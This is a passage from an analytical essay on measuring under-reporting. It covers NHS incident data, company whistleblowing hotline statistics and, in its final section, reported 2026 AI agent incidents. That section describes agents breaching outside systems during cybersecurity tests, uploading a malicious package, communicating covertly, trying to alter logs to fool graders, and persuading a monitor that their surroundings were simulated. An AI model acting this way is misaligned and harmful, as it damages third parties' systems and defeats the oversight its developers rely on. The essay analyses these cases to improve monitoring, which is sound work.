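Only a comparison with case notes could show whether the 29 trusts hid more than the others. The government seems to have recognised the limits of the data. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the framework the government used to judge the NHS's results had four indicators based on the NRLS in 2014/15 and only one the following year, a count of reported incidents. The Department of Health was also working on wider reviews of case records to replace the NRLS indicators as measures of avoidable harm.

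### Intelligent Monitoring and the inspectors

The CQC used incident reports in a broader scoring tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which it introduced in 2013 to help decide which hospitals to inspect first. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) describes about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A trust's overall score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total.

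With 150 indicators the worst total is 300, so one indicator at elevated risk adds two-thirds of a percentage point to a trust's score. The CQC put trusts scoring 7% or more in its highest-risk band and those under 2.5% in its lowest. A trust with the worst possible score on two indicators of under-reporting, and no other sign of risk, would score 1.3% and fall in the lowest-risk band. Hiding incidents that caused moderate harm, severe harm or death may even have made a trust look better, because the CQC also used reports of these incidents in its monitoring.

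Griffiths and colleagues compared the scores with the ratings that large inspection teams later gave, using 103 inspections of 90 trusts between October 2013 and September 2015. Inspectors gave ratings of inadequate or requiring improvement to 39 of the 50 in the three higher-risk bands (78%) and 43 of the 53 in the lower-risk bands (81%). The tool was right 47.6% of the time, while predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right 80% of the time.

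It did slightly better at finding the worst hospitals. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the top band inadequate, compared with 7 of the other 76. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A regulator relying on the top band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

These results concern the overall quality of care, and Griffiths and colleagues did not test any indicator separately. A measure of under-reporting might have been accurate but had little effect when combined with 149 others of equal weight. The inspectors may also have been wrong, or may have been judging things that no indicator covers. The CQC's experience is therefore a warning about adding many weak signals together with equal weights, but it is little evidence of whether a trust's incident reports can show that staff are under-reporting.

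### What the reporting times measured

NHS England put the median time from an incident to its report reaching the national system at 21 days in 2019–20 and 19 days in 2020–21. This includes the time staff took to fill in the form, any local checks, the wait for the next upload and, in trusts that sent reports only after a full investigation, the investigation itself.

The timing of uploads alone could account for most of the delay. If every nurse in a trust reported on the day of the incident and the trust sent its reports once a month, a typical report would still take about 15 days to arrive. NHS England asked for at least monthly uploads, but many trusts sent large batches every six months, just before the cut-off for published statistics. The median delay could fall by two days because a few trusts uploaded more often, even if staff reported no faster. The longest recorded delay was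 36,649 days, or about a century, because someone had entered the wrong year, such as 1917.

The monthly-upload component of the 2014 rating had the same fault. It measured whether the trust's reporting team uploaded on time, so frightened nurses could delay their reports for weeks without affecting it.

### The change of system

The Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE) began to replace the NRLS in July 2021, and the NRLS closed on 30 June 2024. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026), NHS and private health care staff, patients and the public can all use LFPSE. Recording remains largely voluntary, except where a record of a death or severe harm fulfils a legal duty to notify. Reports now arrive as soon as someone submits them, and staff can revise them later.

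The median delay was between 18 and 32 days in the NRLS from January 2021 to April 2024. In LFPSE it has been zero since November 2022. NHS England attributes the difference to the end of manual uploads. The new figure comes closer to measuring how quickly staff report, but a median of zero can't improve, and it would stay at zero even if almost half of all reports took months to arrive.

The harm classes changed as well, as these monthly averages show.

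| Harm class | NRLS, January 2021 to September 2023 | Share | LFPSE, July to December 2024 | Share | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 144,163 | 70.6% | 149,026 | 64.3% | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 25.8% | 68,544 | 29.6% | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 3.0% | 11,660 | 5.0% | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 0.3% | 1,199 | 0.5% | +86.9% |
| Death | 558 | 0.3% | 1,273 | 0.5% | +128.0% |

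The combined share of severe harm and death rose from 0.59% to 1.07%, but reports rose in every class, so the higher share does not show that staff had stopped reporting minor incidents. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Its possible explanations are that trusts used to check the harm class before uploading, that staff unfamiliar with the new form grade incidents less accurately, that different organisations now send reports, and that staff give harmless incidents a lower priority than before, which is the only one of the four that involves suppression. The new system may also be picking up deaths that trusts used to leave out, which would fit the very low rate of reporting that Sari and colleagues found.

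Some of the change arises because LFPSE lets staff record several patients in one incident, and NHS England grades the incident by the worst harm among them. About 18,000 records a month had no harm class in late 2024, apparently because most of them involved no patient, and the table leaves them out. Counting them all as harmless would lower the share of severe harm and death only from 1.07% to 0.99%, so they explain little of the rise. The NRLS combined physical and psychological harm in one grade, while the LFPSE figures include only physical harm, which should have lowered the share. NHS England's *Quarter 2 2025/26 (July, August, September 2025)* still left out psychological harm because of low confidence in how staff were grading it.

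The fall in monthly totals in summer 2024 may also be a false alarm. The two systems together received 288,405 reports in June and 240,693 in August, a fall of a sixth. Most trusts had kept sending reports to the NRLS after joining LFPSE, and NHS England does not yet know how many of these were duplicates because it cannot link records between the systems. If many were, the fall was largely due to the end of double counting.

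LFPSE shows more clearly which organisations report nothing. By December 2024, 2,535 of England's 10,434 pharmacies and 982 of its 6,267 family doctors' practices had recorded at least one incident, leaving about three-quarters of pharmacies and five-sixths of practices with none. Many had not yet registered, and most pharmacies moved to the new system only in mid-2024, so the lack of records so far reflects the rollout more than fear of reporting.

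Later figures suggest that the change in recorded harm levels will last. In the first three months of 2026, 94.2% of incidents involved low or no physical harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Patient safety event data quarterly publication* (2026). The figure was 93.9% in late 2024, shortly after the switch, and about 96.4% under the NRLS. If unfamiliarity with the form were the main cause, more of the gap should have closed after over a year of use.

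Even recent totals are provisional, because staff can add or delete records at any time. A revision of NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)* (2025) raised that quarter's count by 0.6%. It also added each trust's recording rate per occupied bed day, so analysts can again compare trusts of different sizes. The CQC's patient safety indicators relied on the NRLS, so it has had to start developing new ones with NHS England. For now, the earliest usable baseline for the severity mix is July to December 2024, the first six months in which every trust used LFPSE.

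## Anonymous and late reports on company hotlines

Researchers could not count anonymous reports in the English hospital data, and its reporting times mostly reflected when trusts uploaded their files. Company hotlines record anonymity and delay more directly. An employee who has seen theft, harassment or false accounting can phone the line, fill in a web form or talk to a manager, usually without giving a name, and the record includes the date of the incident. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to offer an anonymous channel after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

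The largest collection of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 customers, which together employ about 77 million people. For each measure, NAVEX calculates a figure for every organisation and takes the median, so a few very large employers do not dominate the results.

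| Measure, 2025 | Median organisation | Middle half of organisations | Middle 80% of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.71 to 4.36 | 0.3 to 13.6 |
| Anonymous share of reports | 55% | 30% to 72% | 12% to 84% |
| Anonymous reports whose reporter returned to follow up | 31% | 19% to 42% | 9% to 53% |

The spread is so wide that the benchmark is of little use for judging any one company. An employer's rate could fall from 4.3 to 0.8 reports per 100 employees, a drop of four-fifths, and still be in the middle half in both years.

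Part of the spread comes from differences in what companies record. Those that log only web and phone reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, while those that also log emails, letters and conversations with managers had 2.36. NAVEX also leaves out any customer with fewer than ten reports in the year. Percentages based on two or three reports would be unreliable, but the rule removes the companies with the fewest reports, where suppression may be worst. It also raises the rates for small firms, because a firm with 300 employees needs at least 3.3 reports per 100 to be included.

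Among the remaining quiet organisations, those with fewer than 0.25 reports per 100 employees receive a much larger share of reports about accounting than other organisations do, and a much smaller share about conduct at work. This resembles the severity signature, in which everyday complaints are missing but serious ones still arrive. But NAVEX wonders how these companies explain the purpose of their hotlines, and staff who think the line is for fraud would report the same mix of subjects even if they weren't afraid to speak up.

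### Two readings of anonymity

Most people in the hotline business treat a high share of anonymous reports as a sign of fear. NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) says that lower anonymity generally suggests more trust in the system. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, Keating, an employment lawyer at Littler, calls the growth of anonymous reporting dangerous and blames fear of retaliation at a time when people worry about their jobs. Safecall (2026), another hotline seller, says 56% of reports among its clients are anonymous, up 9% since 2019.

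Some evidence supports the idea that fear leads people to report anonymously. In the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 58% of employees' reports were anonymous, compared with 45% of reports from suppliers, customers and other outsiders, who mostly have no job there to lose.

The recent trend is less clear than Keating suggests. The median anonymous share in NAVEX's data was above 60% in 2009 and has stayed between 54% and 56% since 2022. Safecall's rise may be partly due to technology, because 71% of its reports now come through the web. At NAVEX's customers, the median anonymous share is 71% for web reports, 50% for phone calls and 3% for everything else. If employees switch from the phone to the web because it is easier, the anonymous share rises even if nobody is more afraid. But some may prefer the web because they are afraid, and the figures for each channel don't show how many switch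 for each reason.

Keating also describes a scale that runs from silence, through anonymous reporting, to a steady flow of signed reports. The anonymous share of a company's reports falls when the company moves from the middle toward either end, whether because anonymous reporters begin to sign or because they stop reporting. The table starts with a company that receives 200 reports a year, 55% of them anonymous.

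| What happened in year two | Anonymous reports | Named reports | All reports | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Year one, for comparison) | 110 | 90 | 200 | 55% |
| 30 anonymous reporters began to sign | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| More people came forward by name | 110 | 165 | 275 | 40% |
| 50 anonymous reporters went silent | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Half of both groups went silent | 55 | 45 | 100 | 55% |
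| 30 named reporters stopped signing | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |
| 30 anonymous reporters went silent, and the company began to log 30 conversations with managers | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |

The anonymous share is 40% in four of these rows, and in two of them some people have stopped reporting. It is much better to read the named and anonymous counts separately. When trust grows, named reports rise, but when people give up on reporting, anonymous reports fall and named reports don't rise.

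Even the separate counts don't distinguish the last row from the company where 30 people began to sign their reports, because the figures are identical. For example, suppose a company receives 60 web reports and 40 phone calls, with the usual anonymous share for each. About 63% of its reports are anonymous. If it then starts logging 50 conversations with managers, the share drops to about 43%, even though employees behave exactly as before. Private companies in NAVEX's data received 39.3% of their reports outside the phone and web channels in 2024 and 44.8% in 2025, so this may already be common. Counting anonymous and named reports within each channel avoids the problem.

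### The pandemic dip

NAVEX's past data show why the counts matter. Multiplying the median reporting rate by the median anonymous share gives a rough number of anonymous reports per 100 employees. It is rough because the two medians come from different organisations.

| Year | Reports per 100 employees | Anonymous share | Anonymous reports per 100 employees | Named reports per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
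| 2019 | About 1.40 | 58% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 2021 | 1.26 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2025 | 1.65 | 55% | 0.91 | 0.74 |

The anonymous share of reports in 2021 was the lowest since the series began in 2009. Anonymous reports had fallen by more than a fifth while named reports had hardly changed, which is what would happen if people who report anonymously had stayed silent. A lower anonymous share is therefore not necessarily a sign of growing trust, even if people report anonymously out of fear. NAVEX thinks people reported less during the pandemic because they feared drawing attention to themselves.

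Fear is not the only possible explanation for the fall in anonymous reports. Millions of people were working from home, where they saw less misconduct and did not see the hotline posters at work. That could have reduced anonymous reports more than named ones if home workers were still raising problems with their managers by name. Even so, the falling anonymous share was not evidence of greater trust. By 2025, both anonymous and named reports had risen well above their 2019 levels, and the anonymous share had gone back up.

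### Anonymous reporters who come back

A modern hotline lets anonymous reporters return to their report to read and answer the investigator's questions. NAVEX measures the share of anonymous reports whose reporter came back at least once. The median was 26% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, still below its peak of 36% in 2019.

The follow-up rate among anonymous reporters may be better evidence of trust than the anonymous share, since someone who suspects that the company can trace a visit has good reason not to make a second one. The rate also depends on investigators, because a reporter who finds no question waiting has little reason to return. Like every measure taken only from people who reported, it misses those who stop reporting. If the most frightened anonymous reporters leave first, the rate can rise as the channel loses users, because those who remain are bolder. A rising rate is reassuring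 only if the number of anonymous reports is not falling.

Companies have a practical reason to care about follow-up. At the median organisation, investigators at least partly confirm about half of allegations from named reporters but only about a third of anonymous ones. The true gap is probably larger, because the calculation excludes cases closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports are more likely to end that way.

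### Anonymity and delay by region

Companies headquartered in North America receive a median of 52% of their reports anonymously, against roughly 60% for those headquartered in Europe, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Their median delay from incident to report is 7 days, against 13 in Europe and 14 in Asia-Pacific. NAVEX suggests one possible explanation, that North American reporters may have more confidence that their organisation will act.

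When NAVEX groups reports by where they come from, however, Europe has the lowest anonymous share, at 50%, compared with 55% in North America. Europeans therefore seem quite willing to give their names, even though European companies receive many anonymous reports. This may be because of which channels companies record. North American companies receive 42% of their reports outside the phone and web channels, mostly in person, and nearly all of those reports are named. The next highest share is 29%, in Asia-Pacific.

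If reports through each channel were anonymous as often in each region as they are worldwide, each region's mix of channels would make about 37% of reports anonymous at North American companies and at least 48% at European ones. Both estimates are too low, because they combine all of a region's reports while the published shares describe the median company. But the gap between them, about 11 points, is as large as the actual gap, so differences in record-keeping could account for the whole difference in anonymity between the two regions.

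The gap in delay is harder to explain away. Accounting reports arrive late in every region, and they make up 6.7% of reports to Asia-Pacific companies and 2.1% of reports to North American ones, but that difference is too small to double the median delay. People probably talk to managers sooner than they file web reports, which would shorten the North American median. Distrust may well play a part in Asia-Pacific, where companies took no action on 24.5% of the reports their own investigators had confirmed, the highest share of any region.

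European companies' median reporting rate rose from 0.53 reports per 100 employees in 2022 to 0.77 in 2025. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that a 2019 European Union directive obliges organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels. Some of the rise may therefore reflect new channels rather than greater confidence in reporting. New channels also tend to collect old grievances, which lengthens the delay between an incident and its report.

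### How delay can mislead

The median delay between an incident and its report has been 8 days across all regions for three years running. It is 5 days for reports about the environment, health and safety, and 15 days for accounting reports. In a quarter of organisations, the median accounting report arrives 47 days or more after the incident.

Much of that difference comes from how easily people notice a problem, not from their courage in reporting it. Anyone can see a chemical spill, but a false invoice may sit in the accounts for weeks before a colleague notices it. NAVEX counts from the date of the alleged incident, so its figure includes the time before anybody knew. Some misconduct, such as months of bullying, has no single date. Because delay varies so much by subject, a company whose safety reports fall sharply will see its overall delay lengthen, even though the remaining reporters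 are no slower than before.

Recent events also distort the figure, because some of their reports have not arrived yet. Suppose staff eventually report 100 events from each month, 50 of them in the same month, 30 in the next and 20 in the month after. At the end of June, an analyst who groups reports by the month of the event finds all 100 of April's reports, 80 of May's and 50 of June's. The share that arrived in the same month as the event is 50% for April, 63% for May and 100% for June. Reporting seems to be getting faster every month, although the delays have not changed.

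NAVEX groups reports by the year they arrive, which avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. Suppose the number of events halves in June because the company has become safer. In June it receives 25 reports about that month's events, 30 about May's and 20 about April's. Only a third of June's reports are prompt, compared with half in a normal month, so the improvement temporarily looks like growing hesitation to report. The distortion disappears in August, after the last reports about the busier months have arrived.

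An analyst can remove the effect of missing late reports by giving every month the same window. If the window is 90 days, the analyst counts only reports that arrive within 90 days of an event and ignores events from the last 90 days. The drawback is that the analyst learns of a slowdown three months late.

No window captures people who never report. If the slowest reporters give up, their long delays drop out of the figures, so measured delay falls as suppression grows. In the next table, staff report after 2, 8 or 60 days.

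| What happened in year two | After 2 days | After 8 days | After 60 days | All reports | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Year one, for comparison) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 8 days | 21 days |
| The slowest reporters gave up | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 2 days | 5 days |
| Half of the quickest reporters hesitated | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 8 days | 22 days |
| New trust brought in reports of old events | 40 | 30 | 90 | 160 | 60 days | 36 days |

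On a chart of median delay, the company that silenced 30 people has the best year and the company that won people's trust has the worst. The median is unaffected by the hesitation. The number of reports in each delay band is much more informative. In the second row, the late reports have disappeared without any increase in the earlier columns, where faster reporting would have moved them. The steady 8 days in NAVEX's data could therefore reflect either no change in reporting habits or several changes that cancel out.

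### Surveys and experiments on speaking up

Surveys can reach people who never used a hotline, and Keating cites two. In 2023 ECI, an American ethics organisation, found that 72% of employees who saw misconduct reported it. In 2024 the consultancy Ethisphere, using 2 million responses, found that 93% of employees said they were inclined to report misconduct, but only 50% of those who saw it had reported it.

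The drop from 72% to 50% may come entirely from the surveys' methods, since two organisations asked different people in different years. It does not establish the sharp turn for the worse that Keating describes. The gap between 93% and 50% is more convincing because both figures come from one survey. It is a good reason to distrust questions about what employees would do, and to ask what they did the last time they saw something. Asked in the same way every year, that question estimates the reporting probability. If the probability at one company fell from 72% to 50%, its reports would fall by 31% with no change in misconduct. As with the NHS staff survey, though, fear may affect the answers.

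IZA World of Labor, a reference site that summarises economic research, says employees hold back from reporting for moral reasons as well as from fear of retaliation. Anonymity may protect an employee from the boss, but it does little for someone who thinks it wrong to inform on a colleague.

Other people stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems in which punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant. The paper says such punishment is usual in practice and warns that these systems can give a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. Because the experiment concerns punishment, it does not settle whether anonymity makes people more willing to report, but it does suggest looking at what follows a report. Among NAVEX's customers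 with fewer than 2,500 employees, 35.9% of confirmed reports led to no action.

### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Executives have long disagreed about whether a busy hotline is a good sign or a bad one. According to an article that NAVEX Global (2018) published about research on its data, some aim for no reports at all, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees about the hotline. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

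Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, all customers of one hotline provider. They measured how actively each firm used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. They then compared this with what happened to the firm in the courts and with government regulators.

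Firms with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and smaller ones. The professors gave effect sizes in an earlier summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which drew on over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (roughly the step from an average firm to one in the top sixth) went with these differences:

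| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement costs | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives 3.8% and 9.1% for the first year, presumably from another draft. The differences in lawsuits are modest. The lower settlement costs are more striking, but a few very large cases can dominate such a total.

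Lawsuits, like patients' claims against hospitals, are a useful check from outside the reporting system. Firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits, but they should have had more if the extra reports only reflected extra problems. Stubben and Welch use this point in their summary to argue that reports help managers deal with problems before they reach a court. If troubled firms tend to have both more reports and more lawsuits, the data would understate that benefit.

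Good management could explain this result even if the hotline had no effect. The firms that used their systems most were older and more profitable. In a subsample of larger companies, those with weaker corporate governance used them less, as did firms whose accounts showed more signs of managed earnings. A well-run company probably encourages reports and also gives people fewer reasons to sue. Statistical adjustment can account for the differences that researchers measure, but hotlines and reporting rates were not assigned at random, so unmeasured differences could still explain the result. The data are also proprietary, and the result benefits the company that supplied them, so an independent replication with another provider's records would be very useful.

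Stubben and Welch found no link between hotline use and the number of complaints to regulators. Keating wrongly lists fewer external reports among the benefits that Welch found, and IZA World of Labor likewise says that encouraging internal reports reduces external ones. Stubben and Welch's result weakens the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's check of internal concerns against outside allegations. If employees who lose faith in the internal channel mostly stay silent instead of going outside, a steady number of outside complaints is weak evidence that employees still trust that channel.

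The lawsuit result also compares different firms, while the usual question is about one firm over time. It is decent evidence against treating a high report count as a sign of a bad company. It does not show that a firm whose reports fell by a third this year will face more lawsuits, because the fall might come from fewer problems, a new way of logging conversations, or the sale of a division that produced many reports.

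## AI agent incidents in 2026 and who found them

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a long series of actions on a computer, had entered other organisations' systems without permission. A company hotline depends on an employee seeing something wrong and deciding to report it, but in most of these incidents no employee had seen anything. The developers found out from a victim, an alarm or a search of old logs, sometimes months later.

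Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer tells a model to break into a practice target. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure the model's full ability. The agents should have been able to reach only the practice targets.

### The cases and their dates

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events. The dates for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from a longer assessment that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the company published on 9 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own testing. The table is not a complete list for the year.

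| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Notice to those affected | Publication | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, while collecting logs for an outside investigator |
| Anthropic, three cases with different Claude models | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, with one of three organisations still not reached on 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a search of old logs |
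| OpenAI, use of other people's Hugging Face credentials | 13 and 26 May | Not given | Not given | By 26 August | Apparently OpenAI's investigation of the July breach |
| OpenAI, accounts at two other services | 9–13 July | After an alert on 19 July | Not given | By 26 August | OpenAI's investigation |
| OpenAI, breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to the breach on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
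| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 4 August | The outside evaluator |

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, found the breach of its own systems and disclosed it before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. It also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

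On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders to unusual activity by agents on OpenAI's own systems. This activity was not part of the breach, but the responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face might have traced the breach to OpenAI anyway, since it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

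Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents within a day. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic explains that its first search had left out a set of logs from runs that also had internet access.

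US Rep. Casar's office argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls its search proactive, and the affected organisations would probably not have learned of the incidents without it. But the office is right about the monitoring, because Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the logs afterwards.

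Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample, but if it was one run in ten, and the reviewing software recognised every break-in in the sample, the review would have had a 10% chance of catching each of the three incidents that happened in a single run. It would have had a 34% chance of catching the other incident, which happened in four runs.

In one case an outside system did detect a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded to a public software registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search in July. Victims therefore provide an incomplete outside check on incident reporting.

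The dated events in the table happened between January and July, but the reports were all published between 16 July and 9 September. A chart by publication date would show no incidents for the first half of the year and then a sudden rise. Much of that rise came from developers starting to look for incidents, just as some of the 2010 rise in American air traffic errors came from changes in how errors were detected and counted.

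### Detection, internal reporting and outside notice

The time between an agent's action and its publication includes several delays with different causes. Detection is slow when nobody monitors the place where the agent is working. Notifying outsiders is slow when a company has to work out whom its agent harmed, find someone to contact and perhaps consult its lawyers. Neither delay shows whether staff were reluctant to report. The sign of suppression is a delay between when someone at the developer notices a problem and when they tell someone who can act on it.

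| Case | Event to detection | Detection to people able to act | From then to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | About seven months | Not given | Under six weeks |
| Anthropic, from April | Up to about three months | Same day | Three to four days |
| OpenAI, breach of Hugging Face | Eight days | Hours | One day |
| OpenAI, agents' internet access in May | Almost none | About 40 days or more | Not given |

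Only the last row has a long delay in the middle column. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 and 6 July, responders were repairing an internal server that agents had compromised. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not then aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. The breach of Hugging Face began five days later.

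Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not say what the team did with its observation, so the team may have told nobody, told its own manager, or filed a report that never reached the response leaders. The delay would resemble the hesitation that hotline records are used to estimate only if the team told nobody.

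The team may also not have thought of what it saw as an incident. OpenAI says that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual safety or security categories. Similarly, a hospital nurse may regard a bedsore as an ordinary part of a long illness. In both cases, people may not report a problem even if they are not afraid to.

Response staff received some of the same information on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity. Responders traced the alert to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert and the report had both worked, but the staff judged the situation wrongly. Eight days later, the information still hadn't reached the response leaders.

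A hotline would record internal reporting delay as the time between the date an employee first noticed a problem and the date that employee reported it. None of the developers' accounts gives both dates. OpenAI's comes closest, but it covers a single event, and the evidence to look for is a change in delay over many reports. Anthropic's first three cases have no such delay to measure, because Anthropic says neither it nor its evaluation partner knew about the open internet connection before July.

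### Why the public record is mostly serious cases

In all the cases in the table, an agent acted without authorisation on someone else's system. Anthropic later widened its search and reported that it had found "no other cases of similar or worse severity", so its count excludes anything less severe than the four known incidents. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found milder cases, in which models exploited various faults in its test environments without compromising anything outside them, but it does not say how many.

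A severity ratio calculated from these publications would be close to zero minor incidents for each serious one. At Network Rail, a ratio of one was enough to raise suspicion because regulators expected two. For AI developers, a ratio near zero reflects what companies choose to publish, and would be the same whether staff and software had logged a thousand minor incidents that year or none.

METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for non-public information about the agents they used internally in February and March 2026. According to The Decoder, the resulting report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that companies could withdraw without anyone being told and could redact or anonymise their own information. METR also sometimes held back unflattering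 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

METR says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions about risk. But redactions can distort a count of incidents more easily than a conclusion about risk. A company could have removed cases that its staff reported promptly, so the count of 44 incidents can't be used to judge how willing staff were to report.

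Anthropic also reclassified the three incidents it had disclosed. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up and not in the model's behaviour. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic took their written reasoning as evidence that they believed it. In September, after more tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

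A tally of alignment failures would have counted none of these cases in July and all three in September. At Dallas-Fort Worth, reclassifying controllers' errors as pilot deviations hid failures, whereas this change added them to the count, and Anthropic made the correction itself. It had published the first account quickly to alert others to the incidents. Analysts who compare counts by cause should therefore allow time for the developer to finish investigating.

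### What automatic searches counted

Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, which took place in seven runs, or one run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

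Most of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts presumably contained nothing worse than a harmless web address. Anthropic's summary of the search has no severity category between a flagged transcript and an incident as serious as the four. The search therefore counts the incidents at the top of the accident pyramid but gives only a very loose upper limit for everything below them.

Software has a large advantage over staff as a source of reports because a developer can test its monitor on a known incident, whereas a hospital can't replay a fatal mistake to see whether a nurse would report it. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but weak evidence, since that result is statistically compatible with a search that finds only about 40% of such incidents.

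Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the incidents. Those that watch live and block dangerous actions caught this behaviour reliably. Those that read the models' written reasoning afterwards caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. If newer models argue more persuasively, their incidents are less likely to be reported, a form of suppression that does not involve fear.

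OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved its ability to find that kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. The agents it studied also sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to fool the automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records that its graders and monitors see.

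A developer can also accidentally train a model to evade its monitor. If training penalises a model for written reasoning that triggers alerts, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out. For this reason Anthropic tries never to train on written reasoning, but it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so through misconfiguration. It designed its new monitor for training to avoid rewarding evasion. Otherwise the number of alerts could fall for much the same reason as Network Rail's lost-time injuries, because a party affected by the number could influence it.

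### The four signatures when software files the reports

The share of incidents that are severe is still useful evidence, but it now depends on how the model behaves as well as on what gets reported. OpenAI used software to search a model's written reasoning across one of the training runs that led to the model mainly responsible for the breach. Unauthorised communication between agents was about equally common throughout the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The severe share also rises when staff stop reporting minor events, but here the same search covered the whole run, so the increase came from a change in the model's behaviour.

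Replacing a model can change the mix of minor and severe events just as much. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation applies to real systems. If it does apply, a developer that switched models could see severe alerts fall by more than half with no change in its monitoring, and the drop would reflect a real improvement. When the agents doing the work are replaced every few months, it is much harder to defend the assumption that an organisation's ratio of minor to severe events stays stable while its work stays the same.

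Human reviewers decide which alerts to confirm. If overworked reviewers confirm fewer minor alerts, the severe share of confirmed alerts rises, just as the severe share of reports rises when staff stop reporting minor events. But the developer still has the raw alerts, so it can see which ones its reviewers dismissed and recheck a random sample.

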